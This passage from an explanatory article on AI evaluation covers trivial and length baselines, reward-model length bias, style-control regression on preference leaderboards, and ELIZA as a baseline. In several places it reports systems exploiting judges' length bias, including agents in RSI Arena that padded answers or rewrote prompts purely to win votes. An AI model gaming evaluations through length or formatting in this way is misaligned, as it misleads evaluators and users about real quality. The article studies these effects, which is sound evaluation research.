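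Neither paper reports a trivial baseline. Patwardhan and colleagues compared seven models with the experts, and Mazeika and colleagues tested six AI agents. In July 2026, all 15 entries on the public leaderboard for the freelance projects, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, were AI models or agents.

This mattered less when scores were low. In the original Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects at least as well as the professional, and the worst completed 0.8%. About 18% of the deliverables contained corrupt or empty files, and 36% were incomplete. Evaluators were already rejecting much of the bad work, so submitting an empty folder as a baseline would have added no information.

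Scores are now much higher. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a best result of 15.8% in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for the company's newest general-release model. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that by February 2026 the top model on *GDPval* was winning 60% of comparisons and tying another 14%. They add that little is known about how the comparisons encourage experts to think like paying customers instead of judging superficial characteristics. A simple baseline would help to show which of these the experts are doing.

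*GDPval* has something like a floor in GPT-4o, its weakest entrant, whose work graders rated above the expert's in 12.5% of comparisons. The graders therefore probably weren't choosing at random, but this rate doesn't measure how much a better layout would have helped. The closest evidence comes from a prompt that Patwardhan and colleagues wrote for GPT-5, which raised the model's win rate by five percentage points. The prompt made the model inspect its files as images and fix the layout, and it eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs. But it also told the model to check that its work was correct, so the five points can't be credited to layout alone.

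A suitable baseline for *GDPval* would be GPT-4o's work in a better layout. A current model could be told to redesign the documents and slides without changing any words or numbers, and a script could check that none had changed. If the win rate stayed near 12.5%, layout would be a poor explanation for later models' much higher scores. If it rose to 30%, readers should be more careful about treating those scores as a measure of professional skill.

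A retrieval baseline also suits some of the tasks. In one that Brand and Burnham describe, a government service representative has to answer an email about a retirement savings plan. The baseline would paste the relevant paragraph from the plan's website between a greeting and a polite closing line. That might be a good reply, in which case a model's win on the task is not evidence of any ability beyond search.

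For a manipulation check, the designers could change a few important numbers in the expert's deliverable and have graders compare the altered version with the original. The original should win nearly every time. If graders often call it a tie, they are not checking the numbers, and a model with a polished layout and faulty calculations could do well.

Having experts grade a baseline is expensive. Graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a task for the first time, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 using median wages. One comparison for each of the 220 public tasks would therefore take about 400 hours and cost roughly $19,000, probably more for experts this experienced. These comparisons would measure the baseline's win rate to within about six percentage points, enough to distinguish 12.5% from 30%.

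The Remote Labor Index needs a different baseline because its evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. They also learn about common faults in AI work during training, and Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every case in which an evaluator had accepted an AI deliverable. These conditions make an AI deliverable less likely to be accepted on looks alone, although Mazeika and colleagues could recheck every acceptance only because there were so few. At an acceptance rate of 41.3%, a single model would have about a hundred to recheck.

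For these projects, it is more important to know how much the agent adds to the tools it uses. The early successes included making logos and advertisements and separating vocals from a backing track, which existing image generators and audio programs can do in one step. The natural baseline is to give the client's brief to one such tool and submit its first output. If that baseline passed 10% of the projects, an agent that passed 15.8% would have added much less than its score suggests. Evaluations took 11 minutes on average, so three evaluations for each of the 240 projects would take about 140 hours.

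The one-step tool should fail on projects that require more than a picture, so they are a useful check on the evaluators. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive image from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety points out that evaluators have to open the 3D file to notice this. A test designer could plant similar deliverables, each with a convincing picture and an unusable model, and count how many the evaluators accept.

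## Testing whether length explains a win

When a system wins a preference test, length is the first alternative explanation to check, because it is easy to measure and training on raters' choices tends to increase it. Longer outputs alone don't show that length explains the win, since an answer may be longer because it contains more useful advice. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used three length baselines that help distinguish the effect of length from that of better content.

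### Three baselines in order of cost

The easiest test is the longer-wins rule, which predicts that raters will choose the longer output in every pair. A team can apply it to votes it already has. If the rule is right about half the time, length is a poor predictor of the raters' choices. A much higher rate, such as 65%, suggests that length may have influenced those choices.

Predicting that the longer answer will win provides information beyond the model's win rate only if each side's answer is sometimes the longer one. Suppose the team with the household repairs model finds that its model beats the tradespeople in 70% of comparisons, and that the model's answer is longer in every pair. The rule will then be right in exactly 70% of cases, whatever the raters' reasons, because "the longer answer won" and "the model won" describe the same votes.

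Longest-of-n selection submits the longest of several samples from one model. It takes more work because the team has to collect new votes. It involves no training, so any advantage over a single random sample must come from length or from whatever else distinguishes a model's longest outputs. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* applies the same idea to training data. It describes a model trained on only the 1,000 longest examples in a large instruction dataset. LLM judges (language models rating in place of people) preferred this model to models trained on two carefully selected datasets.

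Length-only training takes the most compute of any baseline. The team runs RLHF as usual but replaces the reward model with a formula that depends only on length. This uses about as much compute as the reinforcement learning it checks, which in 2023 took 12 to 18 hours on two GPUs for a model with seven billion parameters. It shows whether the reward model contributed anything that the formula could not.

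### The 2023 experiment

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B, a small model at the time, on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to general questions, with human raters' choices. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies that nobody rated. A language model wrote the preferred reply under a normal prompt and the other under a prompt that asked, for example, for unhelpful outputs.

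For length-only training, the reward for an output y was

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

where len(y) is the output's length in tokens and L is a target length: 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 156 tokens earns the full reward of 1, and answers of 100 or 212 tokens both earn 0.64. The formula ignores the words themselves, so an answer to the wrong question could earn full marks. The team kept the usual penalty for drifting away from the supervised model.

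They then compared each version with the supervised model on 500 new inputs per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only training | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only training, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
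| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
| Supervised model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |

Training with a one-line formula based only on length came within two points of ordinary RLHF's win rate on every dataset, even though ordinary RLHF used a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. With 500 comparisons, the difference between two such win rates has a margin of error of about six points, so the reward model may have helped a little, but these tests detected no advantage. Comparing the two versions directly would have been a more sensitive test.

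The judges in these comparisons were 12 simulated annotators from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit that uses OpenAI's language models in place of human raters. Singhal and colleagues warned that these annotators might themselves favour longer responses. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the designers of a related leaderboard did not control for length at first because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. Developers' systems later exploited the length bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

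The experiment therefore shows a gap in a method that many researchers were using. They trained a reward model, ran RLHF and presented a win with simulated judges as evidence of progress, but a reward with no information about anyone's preferences could produce the same win. The experiment doesn't show that people prefer longer answers.

### Why training for length beat picking the longest sample

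If the judges had only preferred longer answers, the win rates in the table would rise with length. They might on Stack, where all four versions averaged about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of comparisons, but they don't on RLCD or WebGPT. On RLCD, the longest of eight samples averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, while length-only training produced replies that averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. On WebGPT, length-only training added only 18 tokens to the average answer but still raised the win rate to 56%.

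Length-only training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect this is due to the penalty for drifting from the supervised model. A model could reach its target length by repeating itself, but the supervised model would rarely produce such text, so the penalty would be large. Adding descriptive detail would reach the same length with a smaller penalty. The runs without the penalty support this explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, their outputs became much longer, yet their win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

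The drift penalty is a less convincing explanation for the poor results of choosing the longest of eight samples, because the supervised model wrote all eight itself. Perhaps a weak model's longest sample is often the one in which it started to ramble, but someone would have to read the outputs to check that guess.

Two of the published examples, both from ordinary RLHF on WebGPT, show different uses of extra length that a token count would not distinguish. One question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. The supervised model chose paper cups and plastic cups, while the RLHF model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and then discussed the other options. The other question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The RLHF model's answer began much like the supervised model's, then digressed into safety concerns and medical conditions before concluding that it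 is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

The win did not require anything the reward model had learned about preferences, but on two of the three datasets the longest-of-eight baseline is evidence that the judges were not simply choosing the longer output. Summarizing the experiment as "RLHF is just length" would therefore be misleading. A team that runs length-only training should also run longest-of-n selection to check whether judges are simply choosing the longer output.

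### Splitting the gain by length

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the increase in the reward model's scores remained when they compared outputs of similar length. This length-stratified analysis has four steps:

1. Sort both models' outputs into buckets by length. The team used buckets 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bucket, subtract the supervised model's average reward from the RLHF model's.
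3. Average these differences across buckets, giving more weight to buckets with more outputs.
4. Divide the result by the overall gain in reward.

Here is an invented example with two buckets and 100 answers from each model.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 80 answers, average reward 1.0 | 20 answers, average reward 2.0 | 1.20 |
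| RLHF model | 20 answers, average reward 1.2 | 80 answers, average reward 2.1 | 1.92 |
| Gain | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.72 |

Each bucket holds 100 of the 200 answers, so the average gain within buckets is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, or 21% of the overall gain of 0.72. The other 79% came from the RLHF model writing far more long answers, which scored higher even when the supervised model wrote them.

When answers of similar length were compared, 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The supervised model's answers on Stack were already close to the length limit, so RLHF had less room to raise the reward by lengthening them.

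The 2% figure may be unreliable because the average answer on WebGPT grew from 100 to 230 tokens, so few outputs from the two models fell into the same length bucket. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, and the shares became 15%, 57% and 19%. Most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD still came from length.

The method can also overestimate the effect of length. If a model improves an answer by adding a missing step, the answer moves into a longer bucket and the improvement counts as a length effect. The answers in a bucket may also belong to different questions. The supervised model's few long answers may be responses to questions that needed them, while the RLHF model may answer every question at length.

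A team with human votes can test whether length explains a win by keeping only the pairs whose outputs differ in length by less than, say, 10%. If a 70% win rate stays near 70% among those pairs, length is a poor explanation for it. But this discards data, and if only 60 of 400 pairs qualify, the margin of error is around 12 points.

### Reward models and the longer-wins rule

The longer-wins rule is also a baseline for reward models, since both predict which of two outputs is preferred. The table shows how often each was right in the 2023 experiment.

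| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Longer-wins rule | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward model trained on length-balanced pairs | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

The reward models beat the length rule on all three datasets, but the rule improved on random guessing by nearly half as much as they did. On WebGPT, the only dataset with raters' choices, the reward model was less than six percentage points more accurate than the rule.

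These accuracies alone don't show that the reward models relied on length, but the correlation between length and reward is a more direct sign. Among eight outputs for the same input, it averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. For the last row of the table, the team removed pairs until longer and shorter outputs were equally likely to be preferred. The WebGPT reward model then did hardly better than chance, although the smaller training set may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

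Balancing gave more encouraging results on Stack. RLHF with the balanced reward model produced answers that averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the supervised model, and the simulated judges preferred them to ordinary RLHF's answers 57% of the time, so a system could win there without writing more. When a reward model scored harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because a short refusal is usually harmless.

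In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred response was longer and pairs where it was not. The preferred response was longer in 58% of their test pairs. The longer-wins rule therefore scores 58% overall, which hides that it is wrong on nearly all the other pairs. A reward model that does much better when the longer response won is probably using length as a shortcut.

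The rule of picking the longer response has a similar success rate on more recent preference data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that people preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of about 155,000 pairs, so the rule would be right almost 60% of the time. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, though, the chosen responses were on average only about three words longer than the rejected ones.

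Data selection can reverse the preference for longer responses. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* reports that among the 10% of pairs that one automatic method rated most useful for training, the shorter response was preferred in 80.6%. A team that filters its preference data should therefore test the longer-wins rule again afterwards.

### Reversing the lengths

The best recent evidence about human judges comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 30 legal tasks under prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. In 1,530 comparisons, practising lawyers chose the output from the prompt that asked for better work 66.9% of the time. Always choosing the longer output would have picked it 99.3% of the time.

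The prompts for better work also produced longer documents, so, as in the household repairs example, no one can tell from the votes whether the lawyers were responding to quality or length. The votes are therefore not evidence that the longer-wins rule judges legal work better than a lawyer does.

Yang and colleagues then reversed the length difference. They kept each excellent output and regenerated the weaker one to be longer by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new weaker output had about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these pairs. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

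The excellent outputs were 20.3 points above an even split when they were longer and 6.3 points below it when they were shorter. We can estimate the effect of length from these two figures if we assume that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed.

Effect of length: (20.3 + 6.3)/2 = 13.3 points

Effect of everything else: (20.3 − 6.3)/2 = 7.0 points

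Length thus accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points, or about 66%, the same share that Yang and colleagues report. They decline to call all of it bias, because good legal work often requires more detail. The longer regenerated outputs may also have been better, since the 600 words added to the weaker prompt's output may cover points that the short version missed. Testing a version padded only with restatements would have distinguished a preference for length from a preference for better content.

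In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better output about as often when the lengths were closest (64.0%) as when they were furthest apart (65.7%). Halving the difference in length between a system and the reference may therefore not halve the effect on votes.

### Current reward models

The more recent work discussed here does not follow up on the 2023 result that length-only training matches RLHF. That result is good evidence about Llama-7B and the reward models of its time, but weak evidence about current systems. The more general finding that reward models respond to length itself still holds, although whether longer responses score higher or lower now varies.

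Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (184 and 171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or wordy, but none of the five did. The oldest chose at random between the answers of similar length, but usually picked the correct one when it was wordy. Several newer models were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

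The effect is also much weaker than it was in 2023. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the absolute correlation between length and reward averaged 0.10 across the five models. The 2023 reward models had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ, but the gap is large.

Length baselines should test both the longest and the shortest samples. A team that submits only the longest of eight samples could miss a length advantage in a system whose reward model favoured short answers. Submitting the shortest of the eight as well requires no extra generation.

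Even weak biases in a model matter if people don't share them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them wordier without changing their substance, and found that models used to predict human preferences chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. They ran the same test for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of pairs.

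Developers have proposed many ways to remove length bias. One method, from *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), sorts responses into length buckets and trains the reward model to give a similar range of scores in each. Like length-stratified analysis, this can remove useful information, because some long answers score well for good reasons.

Correcting for length can also replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a current reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. As they increased the penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. The model also expressed more confidence in its answers, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same as in the starting model. This is probably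 because cutting length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that the correction had removed the bias without introducing another. If a system with a length penalty wins a preference test with shorter answers, its developers can reasonably say that the win doesn't come from longer outputs. Before they credit the win to better content, they should check whether the answers are accurate and whether they sound more certain than before.

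## Adjusting for length and formatting by regression

Style control adjusts for length and formatting using existing votes. It uses a regression to estimate how strongly differences in these features are associated with winning, then recalculates each system's score as if its outputs had matched its opponents' in length and formatting. Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard shows the adjusted scores by default, so readers who want to know which models people actually chose have to find the unadjusted scores.

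### How the adjustment works

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote from the difference between two systems' scores, a − b. Style control adds a term for each feature. With length, headers, list items and bold text, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Each z is the difference between the two outputs on one feature, and each g is a coefficient that applies to every system. The analysis has four steps:

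1. Count the tokens, headers, list items and bold passages in each output.
2. Turn the counts into relative differences, (A − B)/(A + B). An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Then rescale each feature so that one unit is a standard deviation across all the comparisons.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the scores and coefficients that together make the actual votes most probable.
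4. Drop the style terms and compare systems by a − b alone.

A coefficient is the change in the log odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. If the coefficient for length is 0.249, a length difference of that size multiplies the longer answer's odds by exp(0.249), or 1.28. Between two systems with equal scores, the longer answer would then win 56% of the time.

Suppose the household repairs model beats the tradespeople in 280 of 400 comparisons, a win rate of 70%. In 300 comparisons its answer is the longer one, and it wins 240 of these (80%). In the other 100 its answer is shorter, and it wins 40 (40%). To keep the arithmetic simple, let z be 1 when the model's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and set the tradespeople's score to zero. Then

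a + g = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39

a − g = ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41

Solving these gives a = 0.49 for the model's score and g = 0.90 for the length coefficient. With z at zero, the adjusted win rate is 1/(1 + exp(−0.49)), or 62%. The adjustment reduces the model's margin over an even split from 20 points to 12.

None of the 400 pairs in this example had answers of equal length, so the 62% is a prediction rather than an observed rate. Its 95% interval is also wider than the raw figure's, at nearly twelve points instead of about nine, because the estimate depends heavily on the 100 pairs in which the model's answer was shorter.

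### From Reddit summaries to a public leaderboard

Stiennon and colleagues used an early version of this method in 2020. Raters preferred their largest RLHF model's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries about 70% of the time, but the model's summaries were longer. The team fitted a logistic regression that predicted the raters' choices from which systems had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero, which represents equal lengths, lowered the estimated win rate to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the RLHF model and a supervised model of the same size.

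This was a favourable case for the method. The references had between 24 and 48 tokens and the models' outputs had to stay under 48, so large differences in length must have been rare.

Chatbot Arena adopted style control in August 2024. In the post *Does style matter?*, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, began by asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude models so low. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

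Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. But these values depend on which features are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients for lists and bold text rose to 0.111 and 0.056, since long answers tend to contain more of both. The choice of features also affects the ranking. Claude 3 Opus ranked 16th without adjustment, 14th when adjusted for length, 8th when adjusted for formatting and 10th when adjusted for both.

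The adjusted ranking became the default in May 2025, and LMArena released the code in *Arena-Rank* so that anyone could run it on their own votes. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the organisation dropped the adjustment from its web search leaderboard and returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style seemed to affect those votes differently.

In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases in votes from a new kind of comparison. The votes favored the model on the left of the screen, and they favored models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. Correcting for screen position is uncontroversial because position isn't part of the answer, but correcting for length and formatting is harder to justify because both can make an answer more useful.

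### RSI Arena

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the adjustment changed the headline result. Ten AI models, working as agents, each had six days and up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a chat assistant from the same NVIDIA base model. Visitors to a website, some of them at a research conference in San Francisco, then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant had written which. The comparison also included NVIDIA's own finished version of the model as a reference. Each agent then received the votes on its assistant and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting.

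The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes in the first round, compared with about 60% in the preference datasets discussed earlier. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

The table gives the ratings of three assistants. On this scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of 64%.

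| Assistant | First round, raw | First round, adjusted | Second round, raw | Second round, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own | 1,182 | 1,094 | 1,134 | 1,054 |
| Trained by GPT-6 Astra | 1,161 | 1,095 | 1,041 | 1,061 |
| Trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 796 | 887 | 1,053 | 1,019 |

In the first round, NVIDIA's assistant led the next-best assistant by 21 points before adjustment and was level with it afterward. Both results are uncertain because NVIDIA's assistant joined only on the third day, and its adjusted rating has a 95% interval from 990 to 1,200.

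In the second round, NVIDIA's raw lead over the Astra-trained assistant was 93 points. In a short extra round, which included some web-search comparisons, NVIDIA won 39 of their 65 direct comparisons and lost 18. Voters evidently preferred it. The adjusted ratings of 1,054 and 1,061 estimate how the two would have rated if their answers had matched in length and formatting.

The coefficients for single features are much less reliable than the overall adjustment might suggest:

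| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Bold text was clearly associated with winning in the first round of RSI Arena but not in the second. The first-round interval for the length coefficient includes zero, even though longer answers won 72% of the time. Long answers also tended to have lists and bold text and to come from assistants that people liked anyway, so the regression had little information for separating the effects of these factors. It used 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. On Chatbot Arena, which collects far more votes, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found fairly stable coefficients between April and July 2025.

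The results for the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are harder to interpret. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens in the first round to 508 in the second. Its gap behind NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 386 points to 81 without adjustment, and from 207 to 35 with it. The adjustment therefore reduced the assistant's gain from 305 points to 172.

If the assistant had gained votes only for length, and the regression had measured the effect of length correctly, the adjusted gap should hardly have changed. The longer answers may have been better because 61 tokens were often too few to answer the question. A single coefficient may also understate how much voters dislike very short answers. The agent had also written a new system prompt that told the assistant never to refuse a harmless request, which may have won some votes. On standard benchmarks, the assistant's median position between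 the base model and NVIDIA's version rose by only 4 percentage points.

One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and changed its system prompt and training answers to make its assistant write more. Another chose between versions using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, agreed with the votes about as well as the longer-wins rule. But agents could gain votes without adding length. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview narrowed its adjusted gap by 98 points while its median answer stayed at about 325 tokens.

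### The French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, estimated the associations more precisely by analysing 137,293 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French-language arena run by the French government. Besides length and formatting, they measured readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. They measured variety as the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words, a measure that hardly depends on an answer's total length.

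Using one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning when the regression left out the other formatting features. Adding those features reduced this to 19.0%, and adding length and language reduced it to 11.0%. The corresponding figures were 16.8% for vocabulary variety and 8.3% for length. For two otherwise equal models, 11.0% higher odds means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%.

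Although these associations were modest, the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard, which uses its own form of style control, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th before adjustment and first after it in July 2026.

Such a jump doesn't prove that style control works, even if few people would expect to find GPT-5.3 in 47th place. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing the raw and adjusted rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of the models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings put the models in the same order.

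| Ranking | Correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.72 |
| Adjusted for formatting | 0.70 |
| Adjusted for formatting, length and language | 0.64 |

After the adjustment for formatting, the correlation was slightly lower on all seven benchmarks with enough models in common. Each difference was small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-5.3 was missing from the Epoch comparison. Science and programming benchmarks also don't cover everything that makes an answer to an everyday question good. Still, these results don't suggest that the adjusted rankings track capability better.

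A likely reason is that good models also tend to format their answers. In the French data, models that used more bold text, lists and headers had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Voters may have liked the formatting for its own sake, or it may have helped them follow a good answer. Both would produce the same votes, so adjusting for formatting would lower these models' scores in either case.

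### Regression or a baseline

Regression requires far fewer extra votes than running a separate baseline for each feature. By Lee's rule of thumb, detecting a true win rate of 58% takes about 411 judgments, so baselines for all four features would have needed about 1,640 votes, more than Huang and colleagues accepted in either round. With regression, they adjusted for all four without collecting extra votes and could apply the result to every assistant in the arena.

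But this adjustment works only if the systems' outputs overlap on the feature. If the household repairs model wrote the longer answer in all 400 comparisons, the votes would determine only the sum of its score and the length coefficient, and any split between the two would fit equally well. Having a few comparisons where its answer was shorter wouldn't help much. If it won 80% of 390 comparisons with a longer answer and 40% of ten with a shorter one, its adjusted win rate would still be 62%, but with an interval from roughly 46% to 76%.

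On a leaderboard, votes on other systems can supply the missing information, because every system shares the same coefficients. The adjusted score then depends on the assumption that extra length helps every system equally. The French data give some reason to doubt this. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among short answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among long ones. Bold text was much more strongly associated with winning in questions about politics than in those about education. A formula with one coefficient per feature averages over these differences, and may correct too much for some systems and too little for others.

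Regression adjustment may also remove real quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), for example, adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Users of this leaderboard tended to prefer the slower model. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from 2nd place to 7th. Claude models with this extra reasoning did better on difficult prompts, though not on easy ones. The reasoning that caused the delay sometimes improved the answer, so penalising slow models could also penalise some of that improvement.

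The influence of any feature left out of the regression stays in the adjusted score. When Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and emotional tone to the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Even adjusting for the right feature can leave its influence in the score. Length-only training on WebGPT raised the win rate while making answers only slightly longer, so a correction for token count would have left most of that gain.

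With a baseline, researchers change the feature themselves, for example by adding headings and bullet points to a weaker model's answers. Any extra votes must therefore come from that change, whatever formula describes its effect. However, each baseline covers only one feature or bundle of features and needs its own votes. The result also may not carry over to other systems, since bullet points that help a disorganised answer may do nothing for a clear one.

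LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was only observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending that arenas randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers.

A team can also check its regression with a baseline by entering the weaker model's plain answers and the formatted copies as separate competitors. Their content is identical, so a correct adjustment should give them the same score. In the earlier invented example, formatting was worth 0.61 in Bradley–Terry score. If the formatted version still leads by 0.4 after adjustment, the regression has removed only about a third of the effect. If the formatted version falls behind the plain one, the regression has removed too much. In that case, if the new system formats its answers similarly, its adjusted score is probably too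 low.

### Publishing both results

Raw and adjusted results are useful for different purposes. A company choosing an assistant for its customers may care most about the raw win rate, because customers will see the answers with their usual length and layout. Researchers who want to know whether training improved the content need to adjust for style, even if imperfectly. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the two rankings side by side. The difference between a system's two ranks shows how much its position depends on the measured features, but doesn't establish which rank is right.

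Publishing both the raw and adjusted ratings also makes it harder to choose the more flattering one. In the second round of RSI Arena, NVIDIA could have quoted the raw ratings to show that its assistant was well ahead, and the developer of GPT-6 Astra could have quoted the adjusted ones to show that the two were level. A team could also choose which features to adjust for based on the results they give. Claude 3 Opus ranked anywhere from 8th to 14th depending on the features used, so a team should fix its list before it sees any votes.

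A fair report on the household repairs model would give the raw win rate of 70%, the length-adjusted rate of 62%, the interval for each, and how often the model's answer was the shorter one. It should also note that the adjustment may have removed credit for useful detail. If the team also ran a trivial baseline, the report should include the baseline's raw and adjusted win rates against the same tradespeople. If a baseline that gives long answers wins 65% of comparisons before adjustment and 45% after it, length probably explains much of its success. The raw 65% still matters, because it means real raters preferred the answers of a rule with no knowledge of repairs in most comparisons.

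## Testing whether a template, a rule or a search result would do

Regression can estimate how much of a win comes from length and formatting, but it can't show whether the task needed a trained language model. To test that, a team has to include a competitor that works without one, such as a 1960s chatbot, a fill-in-the-blanks template or the top search result. Researchers have tested all of these with human raters, and the results depended heavily on what they asked the raters to judge.

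### How ELIZA produces a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the chatbot ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. The program has no information about what words mean. It works from a script that ranks keywords by priority. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes the procedure. ELIZA finds the highest-ranked keyword in the user's sentence and takes the first pattern under that keyword that fits. The pattern cuts the sentence into pieces, and a template puts some of them into a reply, swapping words such as "I" and "you". If no pattern fits, ELIZA moves on to the next keyword.

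*Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) gives a simple rule from ELIZA. The pattern is "* you are *", where each asterisk stands for any run of words, and the template is "What makes you think I am (2)?", where (2) is whatever the second asterisk matched. If a user types "You are entitled to your opinion", ELIZA replies "What makes you think I am entitled to my opinion?" *An ontology-based chatbot for crises management* (2020) notes that when a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA replies with a stock phrase such as "Please continue".

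Weizenbaum's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), he wanted a setting in which ignorance would not spoil the illusion of understanding. A therapist can answer almost anything with a question, and the patient will assume there is a reason for it. ELIZA would lose nearly every comparison in a test of household repair advice, because users would need an answer and it could only ask questions, such as why they think the tap is dripping.

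### ELIZA in three Turing tests

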